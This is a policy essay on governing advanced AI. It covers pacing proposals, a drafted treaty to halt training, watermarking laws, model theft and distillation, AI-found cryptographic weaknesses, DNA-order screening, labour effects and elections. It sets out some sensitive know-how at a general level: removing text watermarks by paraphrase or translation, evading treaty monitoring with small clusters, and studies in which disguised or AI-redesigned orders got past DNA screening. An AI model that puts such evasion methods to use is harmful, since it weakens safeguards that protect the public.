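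Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, stated the company's condition and also wants international standards on when development should slow or stop. Altman said that "pacing" doesn't mean stopping, and that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation before dealing with safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* describes Hassabis's July proposal. Neither "unacceptable" nor "severe" has a numerical threshold, so each company could accept the principle and still disagree about whether it was time to slow or stop.

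Anthropic's condition is more specific, but it allows only a short delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If that is still roughly right, democracies can't delay for a year or two on their own. They would have to reach an agreement with China or widen their lead, which is why Amodei wants tighter chip controls and better protection against model theft.

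On 30 November, in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models faster and faster.

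Critics doubted that the companies should set the pace. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's idea of exempting the leading laboratories from antitrust law so they could coordinate. He thought a few companies in one country would end up writing the rules for everyone. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls were an attempt to capture the regulators. Anthropic's 14-day wait goes a small way toward answering Sacks. Gomez's objection is harder to answer, because companies that agree to limit their pace can also use the agreement to protect their market.

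### A treaty to halt development

Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. A substantial limit on the overall rate of development would be the hardest. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei thinks such a limit is unlikely.

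Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a treaty for that hardest case. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its executive council, which could later admit other powers. The treaty sets two limits on training:

| Size of the run (operations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The coalition must approve and monitor it |
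| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |

The prohibition starts at a hundredth of California's threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the prohibition would cover training an equivalent model by the same methods. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Nobody could have more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored sites and would check whether the chips were training a model or only running one, and whether any permitted training used approved methods. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

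The halt would begin when the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues reject waiting until a model reaches some dangerous level, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. The halt could last for decades. They suggest that it might end once there were strong controls on misuse, and alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. The work could then restart in a single project under global monitoring.

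### How the coalition would catch cheats

The coalition would first have to find existing chips. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory registration, intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use, short-notice inspections and rewards or protection for whistleblowers. They argue that voluntary registration wouldn't be enough because each side would assume the other was hiding chips.

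A secret run of 10^26 operations would be hard to hide because it would need 32,000 missing chips and a large power supply. A run just over the treaty's limit would need only about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt. Electricity monitoring would probably miss that, so the coalition would depend on chip records and informants. If each person on a secret project had an independent 1% chance per year of reporting it, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of being exposed within a year, but one with 20 people would have only an 18% chance. A government could lower both chances by picking its most loyal staff.

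Small legal clusters are less of a problem at first. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to complete 10^24 operations. But they could pass 10^22 in 18 days, so the approval requirement for medium-sized runs would be hard to enforce outside the monitored sites.

If the coalition caught a country cheating, it would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and members could escalate to disrupting the project. A country could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors. With 100,000 H100s already installed, it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days, leaving little time for sanctions to work. Destroying the chips would give other countries perhaps a decade to respond, but Scher and colleagues propose keeping them so people could keep using today's AI.

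### Whether a limit on compute would last

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 32,000 chips now would take about 3,600 in two years and about 130 in five. After three years of such progress, the 16-chip cluster that now needs five years to match a run of 10^24 operations would need just over two months. A single discovery can also reduce the compute needed. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

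This is why the treaty restricts research as well as chips. Its drafters admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them, and some might report violations. That argument has weakened since 2025. Lehane wrote in September 2026 that AI agents can do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days, so a secret project may need fewer experts.

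Capability also increasingly comes from compute used after the initial training. Some of it goes into further training, which a law can add to the total, as California's does. A limit on training doesn't cover the rest, which goes into running the finished model, for instance by letting it reason for longer or running many copies at once. The treaty's inspectors would monitor how chips are used, but reinforcement learning makes their job harder because a model in training spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when it serves customers.

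Scher and colleagues wanted a pause to begin before anyone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run. After that, they wrote, governments would also need more invasive controls on how models are used. OpenAI may already have passed that point, since it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking in September 2026. If so, a ban on large new training runs would still prevent more powerful models, but it would not be enough to contain the danger from existing ones.

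Another objection is that progress may build up during a pause and arrive all at once when it ends. Suppose the world's stock of chips doubles each year and algorithms become three times as efficient. After a two-year pause, developers would have 4 times the chips and algorithms 9 times as efficient, so they could jump ahead by a factor of 36. If the research ban stopped all improvement in algorithms, the factor would be 4. The treaty tracks new chips but doesn't cap their number, so it would reduce the jump without removing it. Raising the limit in small steps would help more, if the coalition held together after the pause. Amodei's slower pace avoids most of this problem because development never stops, but it gives safety researchers less time.

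Enforcement would also give governments a lot of power. They would control the largest data centres, monitor training and keep track of researchers, and two of them would dominate the council. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, since a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries. Their reply is convincing if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, governments would begin the surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

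### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments are not discussing anything close to such a treaty. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed both the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The channel will need rules about what to report. The consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. He added that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. The United States does not require such company reports at the federal level, and a report that met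 California's usual 15-day deadline could come far too late for a hospital under attack.

Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that in November, before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was also meant to share good methods of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. After the meeting, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

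In Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved close to the most that the relationship could support. The announced agreements do not limit compute, require a count of chips or grant a right of inspection. The incident channel could still be a first step towards a treaty, since Scher and colleagues propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding the limits later.

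## Marking AI-made content and tracing leaked models

The signatories of the pause letter wanted provenance and watermarking systems to help voters judge whether a video is real and help developers find out who leaked their models. Controls on chips can limit who trains a powerful model, but they don't help with either problem. EU law now requires AI companies to mark what their systems produce, but governments have done much less about leaked models.

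### Signed metadata

The simplest mark is a note attached to a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for these notes. The program or camera that makes a picture records in the note how it did so, adds a hash of the picture and signs the note with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody alters the picture, the hash no longer matches. Nobody without the secret key can write a new note in the signer's name.

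The signature shows who vouches for the note, but a signed picture can still be misleading. For example, a camera would sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen. The note is also easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists screenshots, resizing and changes of file format among the causes. For that reason, OpenAI added SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July. In an image, SynthID is a faint pattern in the pixels that is more likely than the note to survive a screenshot but carries less information.

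### How a text watermark works

Developers mark AI-written text by hiding a statistical pattern in the choice of words, because an attached note would soon be lost as people copied the text between programs. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), then picks one at random according to those probabilities. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) describes a method that uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at every step, and slightly raises the probability of green tokens. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens.

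Suppose half of all words are green by chance. A 200-word text without a watermark should then contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, the excess of 30 is 4.2 standard deviations. An excess that large would happen by chance in about one in 100,000 texts. The same share of green words is much weaker evidence in a shorter text.

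| Words in the text | Green words (65%) | Standard deviations above chance | Chance of this many without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 1.3 | About 1 in 8 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | About 1 in 600 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | About 1 in 100,000 |

Replacing a word can also destroy the evidence from the words after it, because each list depends on the words before it. If each list depends on the previous four words and someone replaces a quarter of the text, only about 24% of words (0.75^5) still count as evidence, since a word counts only if it and the four before it are unchanged. The excess falls from 30 green words to about 7, or one standard deviation, and about one unmarked text in six would score that high. Translation replaces every word, so it removes the pattern entirely.

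The calculation also assumes that every word is a separate random choice. InfoQ notes that repetitive computer code can cause false alarms. If a file repeats a line that happens to be mostly green 50 times, the detector counts a single coincidence 50 times. Factual text can make a mark harder to detect, because the model has fewer words to choose from. After "Principia" in the title of Newton's book, for example, only "Mathematica" can come next, so the model can't use that word choice to add a mark.

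### SynthID and textGrain in use

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, uses a key and the preceding words instead of a random number to choose between likely words. It doesn't favour a fixed list of words. Someone with the key can check whether a text's word choices match it. Anthropic uses a version of this method for Claude. When Google watermarked some of Gemini's responses, users' ratings showed no significant difference between marked and unmarked text.

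The marketing news site PPC Land reported that by 19 May 2026 Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. People had used the Gemini app's checking tool 50 million times, or about once for every 2,000 marked images and videos. These figures don't measure how well the watermark survives an attack. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo reported that their program, UnMarker, removed SynthID from about 79% of the images they tested. Google disputed that figure.

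OpenAI developed its own text watermark, textGrain, which lets developers set how much of the unpredictability in a model's word choices the watermark uses. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) gives the company's test results for a detector set to mistakenly flag about 1% of unmarked passages.

| English passage | Share of watermarks detected |
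|---|---|
| 200 tokens (about 150 words), unedited | 80% |
| 400 tokens, unedited | 92–95% |
| 400 tokens, 10% of words replaced with synonyms | 66% |
| 400 tokens, 25% of words replaced with synonyms | 17% |

Detection was much worse for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

As with the biology filters, even a 1% false-positive rate matters when most texts are written by people. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays of 400 tokens each, and ChatGPT wrote 1,000 of them. A detector that catches 95% of the AI-written essays would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 90 of the other 9,000, so about one flag in 12 would be wrong. If the students who used ChatGPT first replaced a quarter of the words, the detector would catch only 170 of their essays, and more than a third of its flags would be wrong. The university could require stronger evidence before flagging an essay,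 but it would then miss more of the AI-written ones.

All these figures come from OpenAI, which also reports that textGrain matched or beat SynthID-Text. But Desmarais found, in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New*, that two outside research groups had only just received access and had not begun testing.

The public can check images and audio for OpenAI's marks, but not text. OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations because of the risk of errors. Anthropic offers its text detector to regulators, journalists, researchers and some businesses. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early text watermark in 2022 and later left OpenAI, was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detector. But anyone with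 a public detector could keep rewriting a text until the mark was gone.

### The laws in Europe and California

Companies had a commercial reason not to mark text. In 2024 OpenAI decided against it after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a survey said they would use the service less if its text were marked. A law that requires every company to mark text removes most of the commercial disadvantage.

| | Article 50 of the EU AI Act | California's AI Transparency Act |
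|---|---|---|
| Marking applies from | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 |
| Content | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video |
| Who must mark it | Providers of generative AI | Providers with more than 1 million monthly users |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

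California also requires these providers to offer the public a free detection tool. From January 2027, large online platforms must show users any provenance data they find, and from January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer to record such data.

EU rules require the provider of an AI system to add a hidden mark to its output that software can read. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that whoever uses the system must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a visible label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

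Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that a publisher can print a fully AI-written article without a label, while Claude marks text it only proofread, even though the law exempts proofreading. The first point fairly describes the exception for edited text, though the article should still carry the hidden mark. The second matters less in practice, because Claude can mark only the words it chooses, and a few corrected commas probably leave too little of a mark to detect.

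The law also doesn't define how well a watermark has to work. It requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Desmarais), but it sets no detection rate. About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice that fills in some details, but the code doesn't require watermarks on text shorter than 200 tokens, which leaves out most social media posts and many fraudulent emails.

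The companies also apply their marks in different places. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI marks eligible ChatGPT text only in the EU, and developers elsewhere who build on its models have to switch the watermark on. A propagandist outside the EU can therefore use ChatGPT to write unmarked text for European readers.

### Producers who avoid the marks

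Text watermarks depend on the software that picks each word. When a company runs the model, it controls that software, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with different software and leave the watermark out. From January 2027, California will forbid websites from knowingly offering generative models for download if the models don't add the required marks. This should make marked models the default for honest users, but it can't stop someone from removing the marking code after downloading a model.

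People can also remove marks from the output of closed models. InfoQ reports that a free program that does this received thousands of stars (a rough measure of interest) on the code-sharing site GitHub in less than a day. It deletes metadata and rewrites text to break up the statistical pattern. A missing mark is therefore almost no evidence that content was made without AI, though a mark is still good evidence that AI was involved. Checking for marks will catch careless students and companies more often than fraudsters.

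Fraudsters can leave the AI mark off a fake photograph. Signing authentic material avoids part of this problem, because they can't forge a news agency's signature. But most genuine pictures are unsigned too, and a witness who films a crime on an old phone shouldn't be disbelieved because the video has no signature.

### Whether labels change beliefs

Even an accurate label may not have the effect lawmakers want. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Readers trusted headlines less when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false, and even when a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

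Labels may do even less against persuasion. In a 2025 study, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling readers that AI had written the arguments made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the label. Similarly, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky found that deepfake videos of people confessing to wrongdoing still influenced some viewers who had read a warning and accepted that the video was fake.

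These results make sense if readers treat the label as a warning about accuracy. The label only indicates origin, and an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. A label is more useful when the origin itself matters, as with a supposed recording of a politician or a photograph offered as evidence.

### Theft and fingerprints

The letter's second purpose was to trace models that leak. A stolen model is as hard to control as an open-weight one, so developers try first to prevent theft. They restrict which employees can reach the weights, require two people to approve sensitive access, and limit how fast data can leave their servers. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 33 minutes at a gigabyte a second, but would need about 23 days at a megabyte a second, which would give security staff much longer to notice.

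In a 2024 report, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing staff and tampering with hardware. They defined five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, and thought that nobody could yet achieve that level. This is worrying for anyone who relies on a company's filters or its lead over rivals, because a theft would remove both.

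If a model leaks despite safeguards, a fingerprint can help identify the copy. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute wanted governments to require fingerprints, and described two methods. A developer can slightly alter the model's parameters in a secret pattern, or train the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 100 chance of giving the expected answer to each of five such questions, it would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of giving all five.

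An accidental fingerprint of this kind exposed a copied model in 2024. Two Stanford students had published a model called Llama3-V, and Chinese developers noticed that it could read ancient characters from bamboo strips. The developers had trained their own model, MiniCPM, on unreleased images of those strips. The students apologised and withdrew Llama3-V.

To find out who leaked a model, a developer must put a different fingerprint in each recipient's copy. Meta could not identify the source of the LLaMA leak in the weeks after it happened. The institute overstated what watermarking can do when it called it "effective protection" on the grounds that it makes legal action possible. Even certain identification doesn't recover the weights, and a thief may remove the fingerprint with further training or run the model privately, where nobody else can query it.

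### Distillation

A competitor can copy many of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competing models. A distilled copy can have the original's abilities without its classifiers and account checks.

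In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy customer might produce, so a limit on each account would not have stopped them. On 8 September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and described their distillation of American models as "industrial-scale", according to The Next Web.

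Reuters reported that Chinese officials had already answered the complaint in talks in July by calling distillation a standard technique. That is true, and distillation isn't illegal in itself, but the reply doesn't address the use of false accounts to get around a supplier's terms. Reuters also reported that an American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up as far as they had, while two people who know the Chinese developers thought it was one of several reasons.

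Text watermarks might help to prove distillation. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a detectable trace of the watermark, even when only 5% of the training text carries it. *TextSeal* (2026) presents a watermark designed partly for this purpose. But the web now contains a lot of watermarked text, so a model trained on ordinary web pages could show the same trace. Claude's watermark also doesn't identify the customer. A developer could give suspicious accounts their own watermark key, which would distinguish their text from what is on the web. A rival could still paraphrase the answers before training on them.

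## Preparing society for attacks and disruption

A thief can steal a model, and a rival can distil it, so people also need protection that works whichever model an attacker has. RAND (2026) proposes that the central goal of AI policy should be societal resilience, which is a society's ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides protective measures into those that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the damage. Against fraud with cloned voices, for example, police can prosecute offenders, banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and insurers can compensate victims. The pause letter likewise calls for "well-resourced institutions" to cope with economic and political disruption.

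### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Much of this cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, Gongora explains in *Digital security* that a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers but can't practically work out which two primes produced the answer. Someone who found a shortcut could read private messages or pose as a bank.

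The companies told the US government before the public, withheld their methods and added safeguards to stop their models from helping with such attacks. They also brought forward their own switch to newer cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

They did not name the affected algorithms. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and said the AI companies had briefed him, advised people to assume that the two most common families, RSA and elliptic curves, were affected. The chief technology officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency called the discovery "valid" and said it concerned algorithms now in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. Everyone else has to trust these accounts, which is an acceptable drawback of keeping the method from attackers.

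The warning was useful because a replacement already existed. Without one, the companies could only have kept quiet or alarmed people who had no way to protect themselves. NIST had begun looking for new algorithms in 2016, for fear of future quantum computers, and published its first standards in 2024. These standards rely on different mathematics, which the new weaknesses don't affect. Cloudflare had offered this kind of encryption to all its customers since 2022 (Cloudflare, 2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green had written in July that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

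The new standards may not last for ever either. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two of them. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer. British and American agencies still advise organisations to build systems whose algorithms are easy to replace.

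Several things remain exposed in the meantime:

| What is exposed | Why |
|---|---|
| Messages sent in the past | Spies can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later |
| Websites' own servers | Only 18% support the new encryption, though 73% of people's browser connections to Cloudflare use it |
| Proof of identity | Cloudflare will replace the certificates that identify websites in 2027; it had planned to do so around 2029 |
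| Some hardware | Owners may be unable to update its built-in security after buying it |
| Large internal networks | Organisations have to find and change old software throughout them |

The figures for servers and browsers come from Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* describes the hardware problem.

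Switching to new encryption is urgent even if no attack is close, because attackers can store encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, the hospital needs 4 years to switch, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in 8 years. A record sent just before the hospital finishes switching must stay secret until year 14, but attackers could read it from year 8. To avoid this exposure, the hospital would have had to finish switching 2 years ago.

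Britain's target is 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. The agency considers this timetable sufficient, but it is years later than the developers' own target. Roads, railways and airports are among the infrastructure most at risk, according to a Times report cited in LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*.

### Screening orders for DNA

A person who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA, and the supplier can refuse to make it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at a DNA company, explains that suppliers compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Under a 2024 US government framework, suppliers should also report suspicious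 orders and keep records.

Members of the industry's voluntary screening group have about 80% of the world's DNA production capacity, according to Dr. Web's *KI-Chefs fordern Gesetz gegen Biowaffen*. The share of suppliers that screen may be lower, because small companies can stay outside the group. A buyer who wants to avoid screening needs only one supplier that doesn't check. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines and make DNA themselves.

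Tests have found weaknesses in both the suppliers and their software. In a study published in 2024, researchers at MIT placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. In October 2025 a Microsoft team reported that it had used AI tools to redesign 72 dangerous proteins into more than 70,000 variants, and that the screening programs missed many of them. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it isn't known how many would have been toxic.

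*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four updated programs on redesigned sequences cut into short pieces. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), and the other two improved after further upgrades. Good screening software therefore exists, and the larger gap is probably suppliers that don't use it.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030 and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, a buyer who picked one supplier at random would be refused 72% of the time, but a buyer who tried three would get the order filled 63% of the time (1 − 0.72³). Reporting suspicious orders matters because it gives police a chance to act after the first refusal.

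Governor Newsom signed AB 1864 on 30 September 2026, making screening compulsory in California. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), suppliers and makers of benchtop machines that produce or sell in the state must follow the 2024 framework and publish a statement that they do. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each day of a violation. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in 2021, partly because of its funding. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864* (2026) recorded support from Anthropic and no opposition.

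California's law will lag behind the federal framework. Since 13 October, the framework has covered sequences as short as 50 nucleotides instead of 200. It also now covers sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble a listed pathogen. Eleven days before the change, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared. California won't enforce the expanded coverage until October 2027, and its legislature would have to amend the law to adopt any later version of the framework.

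NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the federal government's new screening policy covers only science that it funds. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory for everyone, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Compulsory screening would also stop careless suppliers from winning orders that careful ones refuse.

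### Jobs and wages

National figures showed little economic disruption in the United States by the spring of 2026. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* summarises the journalist Derek Thompson's review of these figures.

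More detailed studies disagree about whether AI is already harming some groups of workers. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used American payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment in this age group had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, while older workers in the same occupations had done better. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers, found no effect of chatbots on pay or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

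These results can all be true, because young people starting out in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. The two studies also cover the chatbots of 2023 to 2025 and provide little evidence about agents that can finish a day's work alone, so neither is a good guide to the next few years.

Governments have tried versions of the main proposals for other reasons:

| Proposal | Existing example | Status |
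|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance, which tops up pay in a worse job | US aid for workers over 50 displaced by trade | Took no new groups of workers after July 2022 |
| Retraining | Singapore's SkillsFuture credits | Running since 2015 |
| A public share of income | Alaska's yearly dividend from its oil fund | Running since 1982 |
| A tax on automation | South Korea's smaller tax break for automation equipment | Announced in 2017 |

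Wage insurance has promising but mixed results. The American scheme paid half the difference between a worker's old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman and colleagues found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and that the scheme probably paid for itself. A Canadian experiment in the 1990s replaced 75% of lost earnings but did little to speed up the return to work.

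Retraining works best when it prepares people for industries that are short of workers. A large American trial found that general funding for training did not raise earnings within about 30 months. Programmes that screened applicants and trained them for these industries raised earnings by 12% to 34%, according to a review by Lawrence Katz and colleagues. But AI could remove some of those jobs too, and people who would not pass the screening might gain less from the training.

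Cash payments seem to reduce work only slightly. Alaska's dividend had no measurable effect on total employment, though more people worked part-time. In a trial that Sam Altman helped to fund, 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than people who received $50 a month.

Paying $1,000 a month to all of America's roughly 265 million adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. Anthropic's entire revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would cover about 2% of that. A public share of AI companies' income could therefore fund such payments only once that income was far larger, although a government could buy shares in the companies earlier, while they cost less.

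California has dealt with a narrower problem. SB 947, also signed on 30 September, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. An employer can still replace a worker with AI if a person makes the decision.

### Who receives the gains

RAND argues that the value of AI will depend on how much of its benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption. It also depends on who gets that benefit, because an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one.

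AI could make a group richer but lower its average wellbeing. For example, if 100 people each earn $50,000 and AI raises their total income by 20%, 90 of them could still fall to $40,000 while ten rise to $240,000. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, as in one of Jones's cases, the 90 would lose more wellbeing in total than the ten gain. Taxing each of the ten $100,000 and dividing the money equally among the 90 would leave the 90 with about $51,000 each and the ten with $140,000 each, so everyone would have more than the $50,000 they started with.

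Whether AI's expected effects are positive can therefore depend on whether governments transfer some of the gains to people who lose out. We can't tell from a growth forecast whether they will, and developers can't promise it because governments set taxes. Sharing the gains is even harder across borders. If an American model replaces call-centre workers in the Philippines, most of the profit arises where the Philippine government can't tax it. Those workers would get little of the gain but still bear their share of any catastrophic risk.

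### Elections

Researchers have found less effect from AI on elections than many people feared in 2023. The Alan Turing Institute examined 112 national elections held or due from January 2023 and found signs of AI interference in 19. It found no clear evidence that the interference had changed a result, but a small effect would be hard to detect.

Experiments suggest that AI could change more votes than it has so far. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk to a chatbot that argued for one candidate. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of typical political advertisements. The shifts were around 10 points in Canada and Poland. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended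 to make them less accurate.

The volunteers in these studies had agreed to talk politics with a machine, which most voters won't do. If a campaign reached 5% of voters and its conversations changed three votes in 100, it would change 0.15% of all votes. That could move the margin between two candidates by 0.3 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close race.

Defences have had uneven results. In January 2024, robocalls using an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary. Within weeks, American regulators ruled that existing limits on robocalls covered AI voices. They later fined the consultant responsible $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws against election deepfakes, one of them on free-speech grounds. Short videos that teach people to recognise manipulation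 raised correct answers among YouTube users by about 5%.

Courts can also order a new vote. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after reports of a covert social media campaign, and the country voted again in May 2025. AI's role in that campaign is unclear. A rerun can reverse a manipulated result, but it also cancels the votes of people who weren't deceived.

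### Whether resilience is enough

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and argue that it should become central. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by the technology. They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they see alignment and limits on access as only part of the answer.

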